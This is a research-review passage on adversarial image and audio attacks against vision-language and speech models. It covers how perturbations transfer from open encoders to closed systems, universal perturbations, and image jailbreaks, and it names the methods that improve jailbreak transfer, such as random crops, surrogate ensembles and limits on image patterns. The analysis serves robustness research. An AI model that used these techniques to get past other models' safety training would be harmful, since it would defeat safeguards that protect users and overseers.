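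Regions tied to the caption were more stable. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the patches that contribute most to how well an image matches a short description. Their overlap was 0.22 with LLaVA's top patches, about twice the chance level, but only 0.16 with SigLIP's. Hiding these patches also removed more of the important words from the model's caption than hiding the same number of random patches, which is more direct evidence that the caption depends on them.

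GDA concentrates its changes on these regions. It beat the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, VT-Attack, by 8 to 10 percentage points on LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. But GDA's limit of 8/255 applies to the average change, so it can change pixels in the important regions by more than that. When Zhang and colleagues gave every pixel the same limit, the lead shrank to between 0 and 4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from allowing larger changes in some regions than in others.

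### Comparing encoder families

The same study tested both attacks on six open models, using 1,000 photographs and CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate. Each rate is the share of captions that a judge model labeled wrong for the original photograph.

| Target model | Vision encoder | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% |
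| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native-resolution encoder | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT (native resolution) | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The two models with the surrogate's type of encoder were the easiest to fool, and the other four were fooled at fairly similar rates. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many captions of unaltered photographs the judge rejected, so some of these failures may be mistakes the models would have made without the attack.

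Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, found a different order. They altered product pictures in screenshots of online shops so that an AI agent, told to buy the cheapest item, would pick an expensive one. The attack succeeded 82% of the time with CLIP, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. Qian and Kang call this probe preliminary. The 82% is also their white-box success rate, so the drop for the other encoders reflects both the change of encoder and the loss of direct access to the target.

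A more informative test keeps the target fixed and changes the surrogate, as Zhang and colleagues did with LLaVA as the target. The GDA attack's success rate fell from 55.4% with CLIP ViT-L/14 to 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2. Moving to the smaller CLIP lowered the success rate almost as much as moving to SigLIP. With Dong and colleagues' earlier attack on Bard, which doesn't use captions, SigLIP was a better surrogate than the smaller CLIP, at 24.6% to 21.0%. Two CLIP encoders can evidently differ enough to block many attacks. DINOv2 was the weakest surrogate for both attacks, which suggests that training the surrogate on captions matters when the target's encoder learned from captions.

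*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time with CLIP as the surrogate, 55% with BLIP and 50% with SigLIP, but the unperturbed picture already succeeded 45% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues tested targeted attacks on open models whose encoders come from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families, but they don't say which model uses which family. All three surrogates were versions of CLIP.

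| Target model | M-Attack | Yuan and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 62.2% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.6% | 77.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.4% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 36.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.9% | 28.0% |

The encoder's family can't explain this spread. Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP 2 and Gemma 3's is a version of SigLIP, yet the two models are near opposite ends of the table. The attack's real effect on Gemma was probably smaller than 28%. Four older attacks that never exceeded 2% on the other five models scored between 9% and 16% on Gemma, so Gemma's descriptions must sometimes have matched the intended image for reasons other than the attack.

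### What these comparisons leave confounded

The encoder's effect on transfer is hard to isolate. Encoders from different families usually differ in several ways at once, including training data, training objective, patch size, input resolution and number of parameters, and the target models also have different projectors and language models. For example, *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that targeted attacks transferred notably better from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, which has a similar encoder, than between less similar models. But InstructBLIP is based on BLIP-2, so the two also have closely related connecting modules.

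Adversarial images don't always transfer between models that share a training objective. ALIGN learned to match images with captions, as CLIP did, but has a very different architecture and different training data. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) found that ALIGN resisted some of the images built to fool CLIP. The result doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

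Input resolution alone can have a large effect on white-box attacks. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared versions of CLIP and SigLIP with different input resolutions, all attached to the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. An attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the caption score from 116 to 90 with CLIP at 224 pixels, from 119 to 19 with CLIP at 336 pixels, and from 119 to 69 with SigLIP at 224 pixels. Raising CLIP's resolution made more difference than replacing CLIP with SigLIP. At a budget of 16/255, the effect of resolution depended on the task. These results don't measure transfer, but they show why a comparison of encoder families should hold resolution constant.

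### Resizing, tiling and compression

Software usually resizes an image before passing it to the encoder, and this can remove a perturbation. Broad patterns survive shrinking better than fine ones. For example, software might halve the width and height by averaging each square of four pixels. If the attacker changed those pixels by +16, −16, −16 and +16, the average change is zero and the perturbation disappears. If all four changed by +16, the average change is also +16 and the perturbation survives in full.

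Enlarging an adversarial image makes the changes larger relative to the encoder's patches, though it doesn't cancel them. Yuan and colleagues built their attacks on 224-by-224-pixel images, using surrogates with patches 14 to 32 pixels wide. Gemma 3 enlarges such an image to 896 by 896, so each of its 14-pixel patches covers only 3.5 pixels of the original. A pattern that filled one 16-pixel patch on a surrogate therefore covers the area of about 21 patches in Gemma. This could help explain Gemma's resistance, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test the effect of image size.

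*ID-Align* (2025) explains that models that cut large images into tiles and add a thumbnail begin by resizing the image to the preset resolution that best suits its proportions. The model in *Xuanwu* (2026) uses tiles of 448 by 448 pixels.

With tiling, an image of 896 by 896 pixels could become four tiles and a thumbnail, and a perturbation would have to work in both. Each tile keeps the fine detail but contains only a quarter of the pattern, while the thumbnail contains the whole pattern but loses some detail when the image is shrunk. Attacks optimised on random crops, such as M-Attack, should be less affected by tiling because each large region of the perturbed image already resembles the target image. Researchers don't seem to have measured the effect of tiling separately, so this is a prediction.

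There is more evidence on compression, blurring and cropping. Yuan and colleagues applied these to their adversarial images before sending them to closed models. Each rate is based on 100 image pairs.

| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Central crop (ratio 0.9), enlarged again | 59% | 83% | 63% |
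| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

Cropping didn't weaken the attack and may have strengthened it, which makes sense because the optimisation used random crops. Blurring weakened the attack the most because it averages neighbouring pixels, much as shrinking does.

JPEG compression, which discards mostly fine detail, lowered GDA's average success rate on eight models from 43% to 29% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute their own attack's resistance to compression to its filter, which favours smoother changes. But in Yuan and colleagues' larger test, M-Attack-v2, which has no such filter, also did about as well on compressed images as on uncompressed ones. The budget may matter more, since they allowed changes of 16/255, twice GDA's average.

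Processing an image before the model reads it can weaken an attack even when the attacker knows the model's weights. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) applied strong random transformations to attacked images at this stage. Performance recovered from near zero to about the level of models with specially hardened encoders. The attacker didn't know about the transformations, so couldn't optimise for them.

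### Speech encoders

Whether attacks on speech recognisers transfer also depends on the type of model. Those in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) transferred between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn from unlabelled speech and convert short slices of sound into letters. They had no effect on OpenAI's Whisper, even when the researchers changed the surrogate or gave the attack the correct transcript. Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time and can use the clean speech around a damaged passage to infer the words. In terms of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, the later parts of the model may correct an error in the encoder's output.

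Transfer within the Whisper family depends on the attack's goal. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that altered recordings built on Whisper-small also worked on smaller and larger versions. But the sound clips in *Muting Whisper* (2024), which make the model stop without transcribing anything, didn't transfer between versions. The paper's explanation is that the token that ends a transcript, unlike a spoken word, has no natural sound, so each model may associate it with a different sound. Some audio language models, such as Qwen2-Audio, reuse Whisper's encoder and might inherit some of its weaknesses, but these studies tested only speech recognisers.

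### What outsiders know about closed models

The vision architectures of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't public, as Yuan and colleagues note, so transfer results give only indirect clues about them. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only surrogate, the GDA attack spoiled 16.6% of GPT-4o's captions and 12.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. With three CLIP encoders and random changes to the input during optimisation, the rates rose to 80.0% and 66.8%. The closed models therefore seem to respond to patterns that several versions of CLIP share, but this doesn't mean they contain CLIP.

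Differences between closed models are no easier to interpret. Yuan and colleagues' attack worked much better on Claude Opus 4.6 than on GPT-5.4, but this doesn't establish that Claude's encoder is more like CLIP. The same attack's results on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 were even further apart, although both encoders descend from SigLIP models. An outside tester sees only the final answer, and so can't tell whether a failed attack's perturbation disappeared during resizing, left the encoder's output almost unchanged, or changed it in a way that didn't affect the language model's answer.

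## Does an attack that works on every input also work on every model?

An attack can work across many inputs (universality), many models (transfer), both or neither. Most attacks on closed models in the earlier comparisons transfer without being universal, because the attacker computes a new perturbation for each photograph. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such perturbations depend on the photograph, using FOA-Attack, the earlier version of Jia and colleagues' attack. At the lenient threshold of 0.3, the perturbations succeeded against GPT-4o 93.0% of the time on the photographs they were computed from and 3.3% of the time on other photographs.

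Lu and colleagues also optimised one perturbation on 20 photographs at once. It succeeded on 85.5% of those photographs and 61.7% of new ones, so an attack on a closed model can be both universal and transferable. Against a Claude model, however, it succeeded on only 15.9% of new photographs.

### Universal perturbations of image classifiers

The idea of a universal perturbation comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. If k(x) is the label that a classifier gives to image x, they looked for a single perturbation v such that

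‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the perturbation budget and 1 − δ is the share of images whose label has to change. The algorithm went through 10,000 photographs. Whenever the current v left a photograph's label unchanged, it added the smallest change that would alter the label, then brought v back within the budget. With changes of at most 10 levels per colour value, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network.

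The perturbations also worked on other networks. This table gives the share of labels changed for four of the six networks in the study.

| Network used to build the perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

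Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called perturbations that work across both images and models "doubly universal". Transfer was strongest between the two VGG networks, which have similar designs. Perturbations built on the VGG networks fooled GoogLeNet more often than perturbations built on GoogLeNet fooled the VGG networks.

To explain why one perturbation can fool a network on so many images, the researchers found the smallest change that would bring each of many photographs to the network's decision boundary. These changes mostly lay in a small subspace. A random perturbation from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace changed 38% of labels on new images, while one of the same length drawn from all directions changed 10%. This explains why one perturbation works across images on a single network. For it to transfer, other networks' subspaces must also overlap with this one, and Tramèr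 and colleagues found that they partly do.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) reports a similar result in ten classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Universal perturbations of the input images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the researchers hadn't attacked.

### X-Transfer and CLIP

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a universal perturbation that would work on many CLIP encoders and on the vision-language models that contain them. They minimised

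average over x and i of sim(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255

where x is a photograph, fᵢ is a surrogate encoder and δ is the perturbation. The attack moves each image's vector away from its original position without aiming for any particular wrong answer.

The surrogates came from pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders with varied designs and training data. Attacking a whole pool at every step would take a lot of computing, so X-Transfer attacks only a quarter of it, choosing the encoders with the highest scores:

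scoreᵢ = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of how similar encoder i's vectors remain after the perturbation, so it is high for encoders that the attack hasn't yet fooled. The other term favours encoders that the attack has rarely chosen. Here nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices. After 1,000 choices, this term is about 1.18 for an encoder chosen 10 times and 0.37 for one chosen 100 times.

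Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine other encoders, including versions of SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, and on four vision-language models. They defined success as the proportion of a model's performance that the attack removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, for example, the success rate is 75%. The figures in the table are averages over eight image classification datasets for the encoders, and over two captioning and two question-answering datasets for the vision-language models.

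| Surrogates in the pool | Nine encoders | BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 26% | 28% | 17% | 9% |
| 16 | 69% | 45% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
| 32 | 74% | 54% | 41% | 30% | 18% |
| 64 | 76% | 59% | 43% | 32% | 19% |

The perturbation worked well on new kinds of images. Huang and colleagues built it using ImageNet photographs, but with 64 surrogates it removed between 57% and 98% of the encoders' accuracy on every dataset, including pictures of food, cars and traffic signs. Building it from different photographs made little difference.

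Larger pools helped on all the targets, though the gain from 32 to 64 surrogates was small. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 gave a success rate of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the scoring rule and 48.4% for a single surrogate. These figures suggest that most of the improvement came from having a varied pool rather than from the selection rule, although Huang and colleagues call their measure of which encoders have not yet been fooled the main reason for X-Transfer's success.

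Perturbations built on transformer encoders worked against convolutional ones, but those built on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers.

Transfer to whole vision-language models was weaker and much less consistent. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 both normally use a version of EVA-CLIP, yet BLIP-2's percentage drop in performance was three times as large. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, BLIP-2 lost 67% and MiniGPT-4 only 4%. The models' scores on clean images may explain some of this difference, but the components after the encoder probably matter too.

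*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar drop between tasks. It tested universal perturbations built on CLIP and ALBEF to attack image-caption matching. All the attacks it compared were notably less effective when the target model had to write captions or locate objects.

X-Transfer's perturbations contain visible patterns, many of which look like buildings mixed with meaningless text. The patterns become clearer as the pool grows, but the encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on aerial and satellite images, the patterns looked like those images instead. This suggests that the perturbations exploit patterns the encoders learned from their training data, which would help explain why the same perturbations fool encoders trained on similar data.

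### Universal image jailbreaks

A universal image jailbreak has to make a model give useful answers to many different harmful requests, whereas X-Transfer only has to make a model's answers worse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that universal image jailbreaks hardly transfer. They optimised an image end to end, with nearly the same objective that Zou and colleagues used for universal text suffixes. The image didn't have to resemble any original, so the optimiser could set each pixel to any colour.

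Most of the target models came from Prismatic, a suite that combines different vision encoders and language models using the same training code. The researchers added 18 models with newer language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The common code made it easier to test whether sharing a component helps an attack transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 of the models one at a time, and every attack succeeded within 500 optimisation steps. The attacks succeeded just as quickly when the language model had already been safety-trained. The images also worked on requests not used in the optimisation, so each image was universal for the model it was optimised against.

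The adversarial images had almost no effect on other models, even when the target shared the surrogate's vision encoder or language model. Starting from a photograph instead of random noise didn't help, and neither did using a different set of harmful requests.

Attacking several models at once didn't make the images transfer either. The researchers built one image for each of three ensembles of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble but none outside it, even after much longer optimisation. Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one, and the optimisation reached the same final loss. The additional models evidently constrained the image very little. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this may be because an image has so many adjustable values.

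### Transfer between close relatives

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases. In these tests, Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful), and the researchers rescaled the ratings from 0% to 100%. The percentages are therefore average ratings, not the share of requests that succeeded. For example, a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5.

The experiments started with four models that had the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random starting weights in the projector. The first was trained on the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two more datasets. An adversarial image built on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

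Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The researchers built an image on a model trained for one pass through its data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. The attack was strongest on the versions trained for 1.25 and 1.5 passes and weaker after two. After three passes, the image scored about 40%, not far above the model's 30% without an attack.

An image built on a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model that started with the same weights but was trained in two stages. One-stage training updates the projector and language model together from the start. Two-stage training first updates only the projector, then updates both together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point for the joint training. They conclude that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical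 to transfer.

This result is surprising because the two training methods produce models that perform about equally well on ordinary tasks. Someone comparing the models' components or scores would have no reason to expect an image to work on one and fail completely on the other.

In the last test, the researchers took nine closely related models from these experiments, built images on one, two or eight of them, and tested each image on a model that hadn't been used to build it. Transfer improved as more models were used, and with eight it came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, since even the image built on the other eight models had no effect on it.

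The number of surrogate models isn't enough to predict whether an attack will transfer. Attacks optimized on eight varied models didn't transfer, while attacks optimized on eight closely related models transferred almost completely to most targets. But the study doesn't measure how similar models must be for an attack to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues call the models "highly similar" and acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the term.

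### Early-fusion models

All these models connect a separate vision encoder to a language model. Chameleon, the early-fusion model, instead turns images into tokens from a fixed codebook. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tried universal image jailbreaks on Chameleon. Gradients can't pass through the step that assigns each part of an image to a codebook entry, so the researchers trained small networks to approximate this step, which let them optimise the image end to end.

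The best image, optimised on 10 requests, made the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon give harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 new requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. Optimising on 20 requests worked no better, and images built for a single request succeeded on about 30%.

None of the images transferred. On the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, the success rate stayed at zero. On a version of LLaVA-1.6, the rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request out of 80.

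The image behind the 72.5% figure relied on one of the approximating networks, and images of this type may fail even on the model they were built for once it processes images normally. In a related test, images made with the same network succeeded on 70.0% of requests while the network was in place and on none after the researchers restored Chameleon's real tokenizer. Images made with another approximation held up better, with success falling from 71.3% to 47.5% when the real tokenizer was restored. Universal images made with this second approximation also failed to transfer, and they are better evidence that the problem extends to other models.

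The larger Chameleon was also a difficult target for any attack. It refused 98.8% of the harmful requests when no attack was used, and Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. The best universal text suffix built on the smaller Chameleon succeeded only 6.3% of the time on the larger one but 41.3% of the time on LLaVA, so text could transfer where images could not. But the text results were erratic. A suffix optimised on 20 requests instead of 10 succeeded on LLaVA only 7.5% of the time, slightly below the rate without an attack.

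### How far the negative results reach

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks can't exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say that optimising the images differently might have changed their findings. The study covered a much wider range of models than of attack methods, so its results are strong evidence that ordinary end-to-end optimisation rarely produces a transferable jailbreak, but weaker evidence about other methods. Targeted image attacks had also transferred poorly to closed models until M-Attack added random crops.

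The earlier evidence for transfer was weak, though. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported that image jailbreaks built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 worked on other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Niu's team counted any reply that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, and didn't report how often the models complied without the image. Niu's team reported a success rate of about 25% on LLaVA, which is roughly what Schaeffer's team saw in their own models without any attack. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA one of the published example requests without an image, it wrote nearly the same harmful answer.

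In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) produced a universal image jailbreak that transferred more broadly across several families of open models, but less well to commercial ones. The caveat was therefore justified, and the failures of 2024 can't be treated as a fixed property of vision-language models.

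## Why do some image attacks transfer and others not?

Attackers who alter a picture using open vision encoders can often change how a closed system describes it. But image jailbreaks optimised through whole open models usually fail on other models, even those with the same encoder. Both kinds of attack change pixels, so the difference in transfer must have another cause.

### Shared inputs and private representations

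*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2026 revision) proposes that transfer depends on where an attack acts. A data attack changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as a sentence, while a representation attack changes the vectors inside a particular model. Gupta and colleagues argue that data attacks transfer readily, but that representation attacks transfer only when the two models are geometrically aligned, meaning they use nearly the same internal directions for the same things.

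They derive this for two networks that always give the same answer. One turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and reads its output from that vector with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The other stores the same information in different directions, related to the first by a matrix Q, and its weights compensate for the difference:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, so f̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x)

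If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount because the two networks compute the same function. If the attacker instead adds a vector r directly to the representation, the first network's output shifts by w · r and the second's by w̃ · r = w · (Qr). These two shifts can be very different.

For example, one network might represent an image as two numbers, (a, b), and output a. A second network might represent the same image as (−b, a) and output the second number, which is also a. Adding (0.5, 0) to both representations raises the first network's output by 0.5 but leaves the second network's output unchanged, because the second network doesn't use the first number.

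The strongest attack of length ε on the first network is r = εw/‖w‖, which shifts its output by ε‖w‖. The fraction of this shift that carries over to the second network is the transfer ratio:

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction and R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. Its average is zero, and its size follows

average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH)) and P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

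Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. With H = 4,096, the average of |R| is about 0.012, so the second network's output typically moves about 1% as far as the first's, and half the time it moves in the wrong direction. The chance that |R| reaches 0.1 is at most 2 · exp(−20.5), or about 3 in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. The assumption that both networks compute the same function also means that input attacks must transfer perfectly, whereas separately trained networks share only some of their weaknesses.

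### Testing the proposal

The cleanest test used ten ResNet-18 image classifiers. Universal perturbations of the input had transferred well between them. Perturbations inserted at intermediate layers fooled the attacked classifier just as successfully but didn't transfer to the others.

Gupta and colleagues tested language models with soft prompts, which are series of vectors that an attacker places before a request and that needn't match any real tokens. They optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight models to make the models comply with harmful requests, then inserted the prompts into other models with vectors of the same length. The prompts almost never worked there. But success varied greatly between runs even on the models used for optimisation, and the researchers say this limits their conclusions.

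*Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) found that soft prompts with a harmless goal also failed to transfer. It studied vectors that act as new words for visual concepts, such as a particular black Labrador, across three models. The vectors learned for one model didn't work in the others, so safety training can't be the only reason soft prompts fail to transfer.

Gupta and colleagues then tried text attacks on 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic suite, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for image jailbreaks. They optimised each suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14, without any image. Success on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100% for a single suffix, and tended to be higher on models from the same language-model family as the two used for optimisation. Sharing a vision encoder made little difference, as expected for attacks that included no image. Text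 attacks can therefore transfer between models where image attacks had failed to, but the 0% results show that they don't always.

To test whether alignment allows representation attacks to transfer, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved it at several stages, producing 13 closely related models. They compared these models' internal vectors for 100 text passages, and did the same for independently developed models.

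| Models compared | Average cosine | Centred kernel alignment | Did soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the same Llama | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistently, often at full strength |
| Developed independently | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost never |

The two measures differ because centred kernel alignment ignores rotation, so a model and its rotated copy score 1 even if their vectors for the same passage are at right angles. Some independent models arranged the passages almost identically relative to one another, but their vectors pointed in unrelated directions, so a vector taken from one model is meaningless in the other.

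The fine-tuned models also had nearly the same weights, so they would probably behave alike under almost any attack. The original paper called representation alignment one sufficient condition among possible others. The revision calls it the deciding mechanism and reports that aligning the models' representations restores transfer for both image jailbreaks and soft prompts. This result is better evidence that alignment is sufficient for transfer, but it doesn't show that alignment is necessary.

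### Why an image might count as a representation attack

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image sent to a vision-language model works more like a soft prompt than like text. The language model receives the image only as vectors from its own projector.

To check this, the researchers gave 100 small photographs to vision-language models whose vectors had equal length. Just after the projector, no two models had closely aligned vectors for the same photographs. By the last layer, the vectors were highly similar again in models built on the same language model. The researchers then skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the projected vectors directly against the language model, and these attacks did transfer.

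That result seems to conflict with the failure of soft prompts, which are also vectors inserted into a language model. A likely reason for the difference is that many Prismatic models contain related language models, while the soft-prompt test used independent ones. The test with projected vectors helps show where transfer fails, but it doesn't give attackers a way to overcome that failure, because they can't upload such vectors to a closed system.

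### Pixels are shared too

Two models can receive the same image file, so a change to its pixels could also count as a data attack under the paper's definition. In the derivation, such a change transfers perfectly no matter how much the models' internal directions differ, because the rest of the second network compensates for Q. A difference in direction after the projector therefore can't by itself explain why an image jailbreak fails to transfer. The models must also respond differently to the altered pixels.

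Text is also more similar to images than the proposal suggests, because each language model has its own token vectors, which are as specific to the model as its projector's output. But a text attack can only choose among vectors the model has learned to use, while an image can produce combinations that never occurred in training. Two models may give the same answers for every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to those combinations.

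The successful attacks on closed systems are the main evidence that input type alone doesn't explain transfer. These attacks change pixels and pass through encoders and projectors that the attacker has never seen. In their original paper, Gupta and colleagues noticed that transferable image attacks tended to have features their own attacks lacked, such as meaningful content or a less demanding goal than obeying any harmful request, but they left open which of these differences mattered.

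Similarity between models also matters for attacks other than representation attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that encoder attacks weaken when the surrogate and target encoders are less alike. Angell and colleagues found that text jailbreaks transferred better when the surrogate was made more similar to its target. But their similarity measure also ignores rotation, so a text attack may need only a similar arrangement of meanings in both models, not the shared directions that an inserted vector needs.

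### What the attack asks for

A vision-language model that can describe photographs has to represent that a picture shows a cat and pass this information to its language model. An attack that makes a picture look like a cat to the encoder can therefore work on many models, even if they represent cats along different directions. But no encoder needs to represent an instruction to answer every harmful request. An attack optimised to produce that behaviour has to find an encoder output that happens to influence the attacked language model through that model's projector.

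Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this difference in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* One attack altered a picture to move its encoder output away from the original value. The other optimised the picture through whole models to make them write a chosen sentence. Both attacks used the same optimisation method and the same 16/255 limit on pixel changes, and counted as successful if Bard misidentified the main object. The encoder attack succeeded on 22% of the images and the sentence attack on 10%.

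Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do. But the sentence attack's lower rate could reflect a lack of variety among its surrogates. It used BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, whose vision components are closely related, while the encoder attack used three quite different encoders. The sentence attack also had to produce particular words, whereas the encoder attack could succeed by causing any large error.

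Other studies show that attacks optimised through a whole model can transfer when the goal is less demanding. Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders and attacked each version end to end to make its captions and answers wrong. The attacks transferred well among versions with CLIP-based encoders, and also between two encoders from the AdvXL family. They transferred poorly between the two groups, even though every version used the same language model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak tests, by contrast, sharing an encoder did not help attacks transfer.

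*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) tested an attack that makes models describe things that aren't in the picture. Images built using one whole model also increased these errors on other models, especially those with the same type of encoder. Two measures of error rose by an average of about 11% and 13% on the other models, more than on the models the images were built on. The attack therefore probably caused a general kind of confusion, not one specific to the model it was built on.

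Making a model write harmful text can be easier than jailbreaking it, because an insult counts as toxic even if it is useless as an answer to a harmful request. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) optimised images to make models write toxic text, and the images also raised toxicity on other models. However, its main comparison reports only the strongest result from four perturbation budgets for each pair of models, which makes transfer look more reliable than it was.

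Schaeffer and colleagues' images may also have failed to transfer because they were universal, meaning each had to work on many requests. Universality alone doesn't prevent transfer, though, since universal encoder attacks have transferred to closed systems.

### How much freedom the optimiser has

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that some image attacks fail to transfer because an image gives the optimiser too many choices. An image of 512 by 512 pixels can take roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million forms, compared with about 10¹⁰⁴ for a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000.

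Transfer probably depends on whether the limits on an image rule out changes that work on only one model. The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, because encoder attacks also have an enormous number to choose from, even within a budget of 16/255, yet random crops were enough to make M-Attack transfer much better.

Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence on jailbreaks. They optimised a universal image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL, but changed the usual approach by limiting the kinds of pattern the image could contain and by rewarding replies with the intended meaning instead of one exact wording. They then removed each change separately. The table shows success rates on one set of harmful requests. The last column averages Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, leaving out LLaVA-1.6 because it complied with 91% of the requests without an image.

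| Version of the attack | Surrogate | Three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no image | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Image without the limits | 63.3% | 13.1% |
| Image optimised for exact wording | 57.7% | 23.9% |
| Full attack | 72.7% | 45.9% |

Both changes helped, and the limits on the image made the larger difference. On another set of requests, removing the limits made the image overfit to the surrogate, which raised the success rate on the surrogate from 82% to 90% but lowered it on the same three models from 66% to 41%.

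Two of the three targets came from the same developer as the surrogate, though Cui and colleagues say their training differed. On the third, GLM-4.1V, from a different developer, the full attack raised success from 2.1% to 30.0%. An attack with a demanding jailbreak goal can therefore transfer, even from a single surrogate.

The limits may work by pushing the optimiser towards content that other models recognise. The image developed shapes that looked like text when the limits were applied, but had no clear structure without them. Cui and colleagues think many models respond to these shapes because the models have learned to read. If so, the effects of the attacker's goal and the optimiser's freedom are hard to separate, because restricting the image also changes how the attack achieves its goal.

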